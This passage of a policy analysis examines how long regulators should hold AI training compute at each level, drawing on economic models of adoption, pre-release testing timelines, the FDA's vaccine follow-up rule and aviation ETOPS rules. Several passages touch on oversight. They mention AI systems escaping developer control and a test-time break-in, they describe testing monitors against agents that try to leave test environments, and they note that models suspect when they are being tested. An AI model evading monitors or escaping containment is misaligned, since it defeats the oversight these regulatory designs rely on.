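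In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that use the technology would be stuck with it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when improvement is faster because the possible damage grows along with the technology, and because a short delay loses little of the value of a technology whose benefits keep growing. When the possible damage is small compared with what a sector produces, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

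This supports caution in general more than it supports any particular holding period. The case for waiting depends on people learning slowly over decades. In the example, a year without a disaster lowers μ only from 20 to 19.2 per cent, so a twelve-month hold would teach them very little.

It also rests on the assumption that people learn at the same speed however many sectors adopt. With the slower-growing technology, the formula keeps every sector on the old one for about the first 18 years, and people keep learning about the new technology's dangers during that time even though no sector uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and leave this to later work.

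### When knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In a two-period model, a regulator chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out before the second period equals that share, so the regulator learns nothing if no one adopts it.

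Suppose, with made-up numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI also does damage of 3, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A regulator who could not learn from use would adopt only if the chance of harm was below one in three. Now suppose that the chance is 45 per cent, but that the regulator can learn from use and withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.35 in the first period (0.45 × 3 − 1). In the second, the economy keeps the benefit if AI has proved safe, which has a 55 per cent chance, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50. This gain is larger than the first-period loss, so adoption is worthwhile on average.

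If nobody can reverse adoption, early users are stuck with any harm they discover. Using the same numbers, the table gives the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period. In the second row, the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a real harm in the first period whether or not anyone uses AI.

| How the regulator learns | Reversible, 30% chance of harm | Reversible, 35% chance of harm | Irreversible, 30% chance of harm | Irreversible, 35% chance of harm |
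|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | All | None | All | None |
| With time | All | None | None | None |
| From use | All | All | 59% | 46% |

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when adopting a technology is irreversible and knowledge about it comes with time, a regulator who would otherwise have adopted it everywhere should wait. When knowledge comes from use, the same regulator should adopt it in part of the economy, and a slightly more pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise not have adopted it at all, should do the same.

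Gans calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning". It works well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a test might show that AI makes schoolwork harder to assess, but not show the new ways of learning that pupils discover over several years. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

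### What a hold leaves running

During a dwell time, people go on using models at the current compute level, so they keep learning about the harms those models can cause. For those harms, Gans's argument is no reason to shorten the dwell time. The argument does count against withholding finished models from the public, because people would then learn less while the dwell time had the same drawbacks.

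Using current models will not reveal harms that only larger models could cause, however long the hold. A longer hold helps with these harms only through safety research, better tests and lessons from current models that also apply to larger ones. Someone who thinks very little carries over from one compute level to the next should favour a short hold followed by a small step, with only a few users at first.

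Much also depends on whether a company can undo its mistake. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but not the published weights of GPT-2. The case for learning by use is strongest when a company can switch a model off and the harm stops when it does. It is much weaker for stolen weights or for an AI system that has escaped its developers' control.

### Testing on a few users first

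A limited release lies between waiting and full adoption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out when a regulator should require one and how many people should take part. In its model, the chance of learning how harmful a system is rises with the number of test users, but each additional user adds less. If a million users would settle the question, then under one plausible setting of the model, 10,000 users would give a 10 per cent chance of an answer and 250,000 would give a 50 per cent chance. The regulator should keep adding users until the information from one more is worth less than the expected harm.

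A simpler policy would be to let developers choose, and make them pay for any harm. In the model, this works perfectly if developers and the public agree about the risks. But a developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little, and so releases too widely. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company never pays for damage beyond what it can afford. Charging developers in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because the right charge depends on how optimistic each developer is, and a developer could lower it by pretending to be worried.

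Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows full release or caps the number of test users, then uses the results to approve the system or have it withdrawn. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome without the regulator needing to know what developers believe. The 2023 version of the paper gave liability a larger role, finding that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. In a later paper on innovations with uncertain harms, Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many situations, so economists have not settled the matter.

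Between two compute steps, a regulator could use the two-stage rule to let a developer train one model at the next level and offer it to a limited group, without raising the general cap. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as an example of a company running such a trial voluntarily. Their model also implies that unregulated developers will usually include too many people in such a trial.

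The model has two gaps that matter for a dwell time. Its first period has no particular length, so a regulator can use it to decide how many people should test a system but not how long they should test it, which matters for harms that develop slowly. The model also assumes that harm to the public is proportional to the number of users, so an unreleased system would cause no harm. The break-in at Hugging Face during an internal test is a counterexample.

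### What delay costs people alive now

None of these models allows for the possibility that people die because of the wait. Bostrom (2026) focuses on those deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could reverse ageing might save everyone still alive when it arrived.

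Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these figures, an immediate launch increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In the next one, safety work reduces the risk while people wait. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, s the rate at which safety work reduces p, and m the yearly death rate without superintelligence. Waiting another year lowers the risk by about s × p. But a share m of the population dies during that year, and each of them would have survived a launch with probability 1 − p. The best time to launch is therefore roughly when s × p has fallen to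 m × (1 − p). The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if that work is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

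Some of these waits are short because the model's death rate is too high. It uses a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the roughly eight billion people alive. Most people are not close to death and would lose little by waiting a year or two. If the death rate is 1 per cent, which leaves some room for today's population to grow older, and an initial risk of 20 per cent falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to about eight and a half years. If safety work halves the risk each year instead, the wait rises only from 2.6 years to 3.9.

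Bostrom also favours pausing once a system capable of superintelligence exists, rather than earlier, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before that system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards, they can test the system itself and use it to help with safety work, so he expects a burst of progress that soon slows down. In the main scenarios, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 or 10 per cent a year for the five years after that. At these rates, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years.

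The lengths of these pauses mostly reflect Bostrom's assumptions. The best pause is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the times at which he assumes progress slows down. If he had assumed that the first burst of progress lasts two years, the best pause would often be two years. The more general conclusion, that a month is more useful when researchers have the dangerous system in front of them, does not depend on these specific times.

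That conclusion is a reason not to hold every compute level for the same time. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive after five years, with an initial risk of 20 per cent. If governments could bring it forward, the best plan would be to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years. For compute steps, this would mean moving quickly through the lower levels and pausing for long only at the top, as Plan A does for a different reason. Bostrom adds that people who found an early pause pointless might refuse a later one that mattered more.

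Regulators would have to recognise the last safe level before anyone had trained a model beyond it, which is difficult because an ability can appear suddenly, as the results on the Zero Energy range show. A short hold at every level gives some protection against misjudging this. It also does less harm than the daily death toll implies, because people keep using current models in medicine during a hold. Researchers also keep improving their methods, so a year's hold probably delays later systems by less than a year.

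### When waiting stops paying

A regulator can use a simple stopping rule to weigh what is lost by delay against the chance of learning something. Suppose the regulator is holding compute at a given level and decides each month whether to hold it there for another month.

- Each extra month costs 1 unit, the value of having the next models a month sooner.
- Current models may have a flaw that larger ones would share and that would cause a disaster at the next level. Taking the step without noticing the flaw would cost 100 units, as much as 100 months of delay.
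- The chance of finding such a flaw is 4 per cent in the first month. It falls by a fifth each month as long as nobody finds one, because people notice the most obvious flaws first.

Holding for another month is worthwhile if the chance of finding the flaw in that month, multiplied by the loss that finding it would prevent, is greater than the loss from the delay.

| Month | Chance of finding a fatal flaw | Expected loss prevented | Cost of the month |
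|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.05% | 1.05 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.84% | 0.84 | 1 |

The regulator should hold for seven months, during which there is a 15 per cent chance of finding a fatal flaw. If nobody has found one by then, there is still about a 4 per cent chance that holding indefinitely would reveal one, but the expected loss from each further month of delay is greater than the expected benefit.

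In general, let h be the chance in the first month, f the fraction of that chance that carries over from each month to the next, D the loss and c the monthly cost. Holding for month k is worthwhile if h × f^(k − 1) × D is greater than c. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Months worth holding |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Each month of delay costs 2 units instead of 1 | 4 |
| The chance of a finding falls by a tenth each month instead of a fifth | 14 |
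| An unnoticed flaw costs 1,000 units instead of 100 | 17 |

Making the disaster ten times worse adds only ten months to the wait, because the chance of finding anything falls so quickly. How quickly it falls matters about as much as how bad the disaster would be, but people arguing about pausing discuss it far less.

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about what happens to h when nobody uses the current models. If most findings come from use, keeping those models from the public might cut h from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The first month of a hold would then prevent an expected loss of 0.4 units at a cost of 1, so the hold would not be worth starting. If people learn just as much without any use, h stays at 4 per cent and the hold should still last seven months. If only half of the flaws that would be fatal at the next level can be found in current models, h is 2 per cent and the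 hold should last four months.

The month-by-month comparison can also go badly wrong when harms take time to appear. Suppose nobody can find a problem in the first two months, and the chances of finding one then follow the same pattern as before. A regulator who looked only one month ahead would see a loss of 1 and no benefit, and would end the hold at once. But the next seven months bring a net benefit of about 8 units, more than enough to offset the loss from the first two, so the right hold is nine months. Regulators therefore need some idea of how long problems take to surface before they can use a rule like this.

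### Catastrophe, fairness and doubtful probabilities

One objection is that these calculations assign a value to things that can't be valued this way. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and leaves existential risk to other work. Acemoglu and Lensman's example caps the damage in each sector at five times the sector's output, and they note that greater risk aversion could change their results a great deal. Bostrom counts human extinction, but only as the years of life that people now alive would lose. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that risks of a few per cent could easily look like a rational gamble for humanity. Binder found this surprising and described it as very speculative.

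In the worked example, even if the loss from a catastrophe were a million times as large, it would be worth holding for only 69 months, because by then there would be almost nothing left to find. That does not mean the next step would be safe in month 70. The rule assumes that the regulator will eventually take the step, and finds only the point at which more waiting stops helping. Suppose there were a further 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw that no study of current models could reveal. The next step would then carry an expected loss of 5 units, or 5 million with the larger loss, however long the regulator waited. Someone who finds that unacceptable needs a reason to refuse the step altogether, or a better way of looking for flaws.

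A second objection concerns who gains and who loses from delay. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than people who are young and comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best wait becomes shorter. His calculation gives no weight to people who have not been born, although extinction would prevent them from ever living. Acemoglu and Lensman, and Guerreiro and colleagues, expect unregulated developers to move too fast because they earn the profits of speed and bear only part of the harm.

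Some people reject Bostrom's argument even though it is meant to help them. Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, wanted to reach 65 without dying in an AI catastrophe. He called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of life-years leaves out. One added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective, which he did not endorse as the whole truth, and that concern for ageing parents points in the opposite direction from concern for children.

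The probabilities are the weakest part of all these calculations. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and stress how uncertain their numbers are. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers. In the worked example, doubling one number or multiplying another by ten moved the answer from 4 months to 17, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by more than that. Whoever chooses the probabilities therefore largely determines the length of the hold, and the developers who know the models best also have the most to gain from low estimates.

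During the hold, regulators can roughly check the assumption that the chance of discovering a serious new kind of failure falls by a fifth each month. If people are still discovering such failures as often in the sixth month as in the first, the assumption is wrong and the planned hold is too short.

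## What pushes the intervals to shrink, and what has held them?

A regulator who finds that a planned holding period is too short has to seek an extension from companies that want a shorter wait. Nobody has yet enforced a minimum holding period between compute steps, so the evidence on how well one would last comes from related rules and practices.

### Less time for outside testers

Companies often let outside organisations test a model before launching it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled in 2026 and a person spot-checked, lists how long the testers had.

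| Model | Launch | Outside testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting testers about 7 months ahead |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days, with an earlier version |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: access 4 weeks ahead, 3 weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: 2 weeks |
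| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI: 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI: 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: 8 days |

The fall from months to days is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-4's seven months are counted from the start of recruitment, and OpenAI did not publish how long each tester had the model. Most of the fall came during 2024, with no steady trend since. The list also leaves out models whose developers published no testing times, so it may not be typical.

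Even these figures can overstate the time for testing. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch, but by one account had less than a week to evaluate it. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice". Testers may also receive a different version from the one released to the public.

A short testing window can leave a model without a formal outside assessment, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without one.

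Launches have also come closer together. OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. It then launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 56 days after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 came 73 days later. The actual gaps may be even shorter, because this list omits some launches.

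The European Union's four-week guideline for most evaluations would take up half of a 56-day gap between launches. At nelsondp's pace of one launch every four to six weeks, it would take up at least two-thirds.

These dates don't prove that rivalry caused the hurry, since testers may also have become faster. But the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" blamed competition, and investors also have a stake in speed. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in the same shares. A regulator who lengthened a hold could therefore expect complaints from investors, savers and the companies.

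Without enforcement, rivalry can shorten a holding period a little at a time. Suppose two companies agree to stay at one compute level for twelve months. If one starts its next training run after eleven months, it gains a month on the other. A company that expects its rival to do this has a reason to start its own run after ten months.

### The cost of idle chips

A hold can also idle chips that companies bought for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and training, leaving that half idle would waste about $54 million a day, or nearly $20 billion over a twelve-month hold, as a rough upper limit.

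Under a compute cap, the company could still use its chips to train several models at the permitted size, run experiments or serve more customers. Lifland and colleagues consider serving existing models the clearest way to earn money from compute that a slowdown frees, and safety research could use some of the rest. If the chips earned 80 per cent as much in their new use (a made-up figure), the loss would fall from $54 million a day to about $11 million.

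The loss would be largest under a full pause. In the strictest of Lifland and colleagues' options, companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers, so any capacity that customers don't buy stands idle. Under a stepped cap, a company that had built data centres for a level two or three steps ahead would lose more than its rivals, and would have the most reason to lobby for raising the cap early.

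### How long one country can hold alone

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI capability by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered. Without newer American work to copy, Chinese companies would advance more slowly.

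They conclude that the United States can gain "at most a year or so" by slowing down on its own, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. A single twelve-month halt would therefore use up the whole lead.

The invented ladder is less drastic, because American companies would keep building larger models. Under a cap that triples each year, they would need twelve months for the growth in compute that takes about eight months at the recent rate of fivefold a year. If Chinese companies kept growing fivefold a year, they would catch up by about four months a year, so a lead of four to eight months would last for only one or two levels of the ladder. This estimate counts only training compute. It leaves out the help that Chinese companies get from American models, and including that would make the lead last longer.

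Lifland and colleagues still favour starting alone, because China might follow and the United States could speed up again if it was about to fall behind. The option to speed up makes a hold easier to accept but less credible. If companies expect the government to abandon the timetable as soon as China gets close, they will order chips and prepare training runs for an early end to the hold.

Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead over China when it matters most. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from being able to keep out thieves backed by a foreign government. If the companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately.

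### Minimum and maximum clocks

A dwell time is the minimum wait before anyone may take the next step. Some review periods instead limit how long the reviewer may take. A headline such as "30-day review" could describe either.

The current American review period is a maximum. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release such a model to other trusted partners. One day's access would be within the limit. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

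This period shrank before it took effect. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in its analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Twelve days later, the order set the limit at 30 days without giving a reason for the number.

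CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The threshold that determines which models the order covers is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check.

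In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter review with a time limit. Its blueprint for a federal law would eventually require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release. If the center missed the legal deadline for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The center's findings could not block a release, but the developer would have to publish them along with its response.

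In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology mark-up of the blueprint, Khan (2026) identifies the deadline as a central weakness because the requirement would have the least force when evaluators were most overloaded. Khan suggests funding evaluators in line with their workload, or giving them a time-limited extension when they miss the deadline. Khan accepts that OpenAI's design has a legitimate aim, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

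The table compares some possible rules, using invented periods. It gives the earliest day a developer could release a model if the evaluators start on day 0 and find nothing wrong.

| Rule | Evaluation takes 10 days | Evaluation takes 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day minimum, no gate | Day 30 | Day 30, before the result |
| 30-day minimum with a gate | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| 30-day maximum | Day 10 | Day 30, before the result |
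| 30-day maximum with a possible 20-day extension | Day 10 | Day 45 |

The two kinds of clock also affect developers' incentives to cooperate with evaluators. Under a maximum, a developer that expects a bad result benefits from slow evaluators, so it has little reason to answer their questions promptly. Under a minimum with a gate, the developer wants the evaluators to finish by the time the minimum ends.

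A maximum review period protects companies from a regulator who never decides, which one signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" feared. A law on compute steps could set both a minimum period for collecting evidence and a deadline for the decision that follows. But neither the executive order nor OpenAI's blueprint would delay the next training run, because both reviews concern release.

### Two months for a COVID-19 vaccine

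In 2020 the FDA kept a minimum observation period for COVID-19 vaccines despite objections from the White House. Drug companies wanted to offer the vaccines under an emergency use authorisation, which allows a medical product to be used before full approval. The FDA wanted them first to follow at least half the participants in their final-stage trials for at least two months after the last dose.

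Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior vaccine officials at the FDA, explained the two months of safety follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months left time to notice and examine them. The second month might also show whether the body's early protection had started to fade. The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up for full approval, and Krause and Gruber justified the shorter period by citing the urgency of the pandemic and long experience with other vaccines.

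Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological medicines, said more informally that officials had in mind reactions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and chose a number "where the bulk of people might be past that point". *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the officials also expected the trials to be large enough for at least 3,000 people to have passed two months.

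The 60-day rule became political because by September it was clear that it would prevent any authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November. Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner, later told a House investigation that officials in the health secretary's office had questioned the amount of data. He said that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and others had then objected to the 60 days. The investigation was run by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said that the White House might not approve it.

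The guidance stayed at the White House for weeks. Hahn resisted changing it because the press would report any change and the public would trust the vaccines less. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month figure anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows called to say that the full guidance was approved.

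Two administration officials denied to reporters that anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had simply gone through review, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). Roll Call reported that Trump tweeted that night that the new rules were "Just another political hit job!", which suggests that the number was unwelcome.

Some of the FDA's advisers thought two months was too short. At their meeting on 22 October, the consumer representative Sheldon Toubman pointed out that the World Health Organization recommended three. Amanda Cohn of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was more worried about rare reactions that a trial of 30,000 people would miss (Mezher, 2020, *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions as first readouts loom*). By the rule of three, if half of those people receive the vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the trial rules out only rates above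 one in 5,000. Cohn wanted strong monitoring after authorisation to find anything rarer.

However, the advisers broadly agreed that the FDA should not accept less than its guidance required (Fink, 2020, *Update from the Vaccines and Related Biologics Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting*). RAPS reported that Pfizer applied on 20 November with a median of two months' follow-up. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced Britain's authorisation of the vaccine on 2 December, and the FDA authorised it nine days later.

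### Why the two months held

Being able to explain the number in a sentence helped the FDA. Anyone who wanted a one-month rule would have had to say why it was safe to miss reactions that began in the fifth or sixth week. Officials could also use the reason to judge how much flexibility to allow. Marks said that a median of seven weeks, which was still longer than six, would not be a problem (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). Once the FDA had published the figure and the reason, nobody could shorten the period without others noticing.

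AI regulators do not have decades of comparable experience. The problems compared earlier took anywhere from days to 25 months to become public, so no single number covers them as well as six weeks covers reactions to vaccines. A regulator could still justify a minimum with one kind of failure, for example by citing the 69 days that OpenAI needed to understand what its agents were doing. Anyone who wanted to cut a 90-day minimum to 30 days would then have to explain why the next such failure would be discovered sooner. The American executive order gives no such reason for its 30 days, and because the framework is unpublished, outsiders could not easily tell whether officials had cut the period again.

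The two-month rule also applied to every competitor. The guidance was not legally binding, but only the FDA could authorise a vaccine for the American market, and it expected the same data from everyone. As with the common deadline in "Rolling Thresholds", a careful company did not fall behind its competitors by waiting. The companies had already shown some willingness to show restraint together in early September, when the heads of nine of them promised to apply only after a final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective (Dyer, 2020, *Covid-19*).

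A law could do the same for American AI companies, whereas Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run binds only Anthropic. A cap on compute may also be easier to apply equally than a judgement about each model's risk, because it leaves less room for pressure from companies or misuse by governments. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press risk assessors to find their systems safe, and note that a government could use such assessments to punish a company it disliked.

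Foreign competitors are a harder problem for AI than they were for vaccines. Britain's earlier authorisation did Americans no harm and did not give the FDA a strong reason to abandon its rule. If a Chinese company trained a model above the American cap, officials in Washington might see it as a military threat, and the rest of the hold would be harder to defend. An agreement covering both countries would remove much of this pressure, but inspectors would need to be able to check that both complied.

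Breaking the vaccine rule would also have harmed those who wanted to break it. A company could not sell its vaccine without authorisation, and a hurried authorisation might have left it with a product that people refused to take. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, could not imagine a company challenging the agency, because the companies needed the public to see that the FDA had approved their work. The White House faced a similar difficulty. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the follow-up short could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation.

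An AI company would not automatically face such a consequence. Customers can't see how much compute went into a model, and many would probably welcome a better one. A company that wanted a larger model mainly for its own research would not need customers' trust at all. The deterrent would have to come from inspections and penalties. Lifland and colleagues think whistleblower interviews, backed by harsh penalties, might be enough to check how American companies divide their compute, although they would prefer auditors inside the companies. Internationally, Plan A relies on countries threatening to destroy each other's new data centres.

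The FDA also had to resist pressure to act before the election for only about seven weeks, from mid-September until the vote. A ladder of five yearly compute steps would have to last through at least one presidential election, and each year companies with unused chips could argue again for taking the next step early.

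## Should the period be set by the calendar, by use or by findings?

A holding period could end on a set date, after a set amount of use, or when regulators have answers to questions they chose at the start. Companies that want to take the next compute step early will argue about whichever condition the law sets, and each condition gives them different reasons to cooperate and different ways to cheat.

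### Ending on a date

A fixed date guarantees that time passes whatever else happens, and time is needed for slow harms to appear and for outside researchers to do their work. Nobody can fake a date, and companies can plan their chip orders around it.

A holding period set by the calendar can end even if nobody has used the model. A company could reserve its best model at the permitted compute level for its own staff, or release it eleven months into a twelve-month hold, leaving the regulator one month of public use to judge. A fixed date also helps companies that are behind, because the leaders can't train anything larger until then. A company six months behind would have time to reach the same level of compute.

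### Ending after a set amount of use

A use requirement would close that gap, since the chance of seeing a rare harm depends on the number of sessions as well as the number of days. If regulators required two billion monitored sessions, for example, a company whose models handle 10 million a day would reach that total in 200 days, but one with a million a day would need about five and a half years. The rule would therefore favour companies with the most customers. Regulators could add up the use of all models at the same level, but then a little-used model would benefit from the record of a popular rival.

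A company could also inflate its session count by giving access away or having its own agents talk to the model all night. Even genuine use may be the wrong kind, because two billion requests for recipes reveal little about an agent that controls someone's bank account. Regulators would have to exclude the company's own traffic and count risky kinds of use separately. Setting the period by use would also reward companies for releasing a new model quickly to as many people as possible, when its dangers are least understood.

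### Twin-engined aircraft over the ocean

Aviation has used such a requirement for decades. If one engine of a twin-engined aeroplane fails over the sea, the aeroplane has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, allowed flights up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

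The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes the experience the agency required at each step. The world fleet of a given combination of aeroplane and engine had to have accumulated 250,000 hours in service. An airline also needed twelve months' experience with the combination before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another twelve months of such flights before it could go to 180. Other airlines' flights counted towards the 250,000 hours, but each airline had to complete the twelve-month periods itself.

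The FAA could adjust these periods. An airline might wait less if it had a good record with a related engine, or longer if its aircraft had not yet reached their first heavy maintenance check. An AI regulator could likewise extend a hold if people had not yet used the model long enough for slow harms to appear.

The FAA's *Appendix K to Part 25*, the current standard for aircraft makers, requires a low rate of in-flight engine shutdowns as well as a large number of engine-hours. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. At the 180-minute limit, 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate roughly. If engines fail independently, the chance that the remaining engine also stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Engineers can therefore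 estimate the risk of a disaster too rare to observe by counting single-engine shutdowns, which are more common and which passengers normally survive.

AI regulators can't yet do the same calculation. They could count how often a model misbehaves and how often monitoring misses it, but multiplying the two rates would be misleading if both failures had the same cause. For example, a monitor that is a copy of the model may share its blind spots.

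The FAA later allowed airlines to skip the wait. On the accelerated route, an airline can begin long flights without first gaining service experience with the aeroplane and engine. It applies six months ahead, shows that its maintenance and flight procedures work, and passes a series of reviews that continue until at least six months after the flights begin. By 2008, most approvals since the route opened had come this way.

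Aircraft makers have a choice too. They can replace the 250,000 hours with extensive tests, or combine most of those tests with only 15,000 engine-hours of service. By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a shutdown would rule out only rates above 0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is ten times the 180-minute limit. Approval therefore depends mainly on the tests, on an inspection of the dismantled engine afterwards, and on proof that the maker has corrected the faults of its earlier aircraft.

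Regulators could accept so little service experience because engineers had learned why engines fail. AI companies could similarly earn a faster route, perhaps after their tests at two successive levels had predicted the problems that later appeared in use. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a promising start, but it would be too early to open such a route now, because the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had also done well in its tests and models increasingly suspect when they are being tested.

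### Ending when regulators have their answers

A rule based on findings would require the findings themselves, which a set number of days or sessions only makes more likely. For example, regulators might ask whether a company's monitoring can catch agents that try to leave a test environment, and have testers stage such attempts. If the monitoring caught 59 out of 59, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of attempts like those. A well-prepared company could finish that test in a few weeks. If this were the only question, the hold would then end before anyone had found problems that take longer to appear and that nobody had thought to ask about.

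A holding period that ends when a question is answered works worse if the question is vague. Bores and colleagues say companies must work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race to build more capable AI. They propose no way to measure this, so a company could claim next month that it had happened and a critic could dispute the claim indefinitely.

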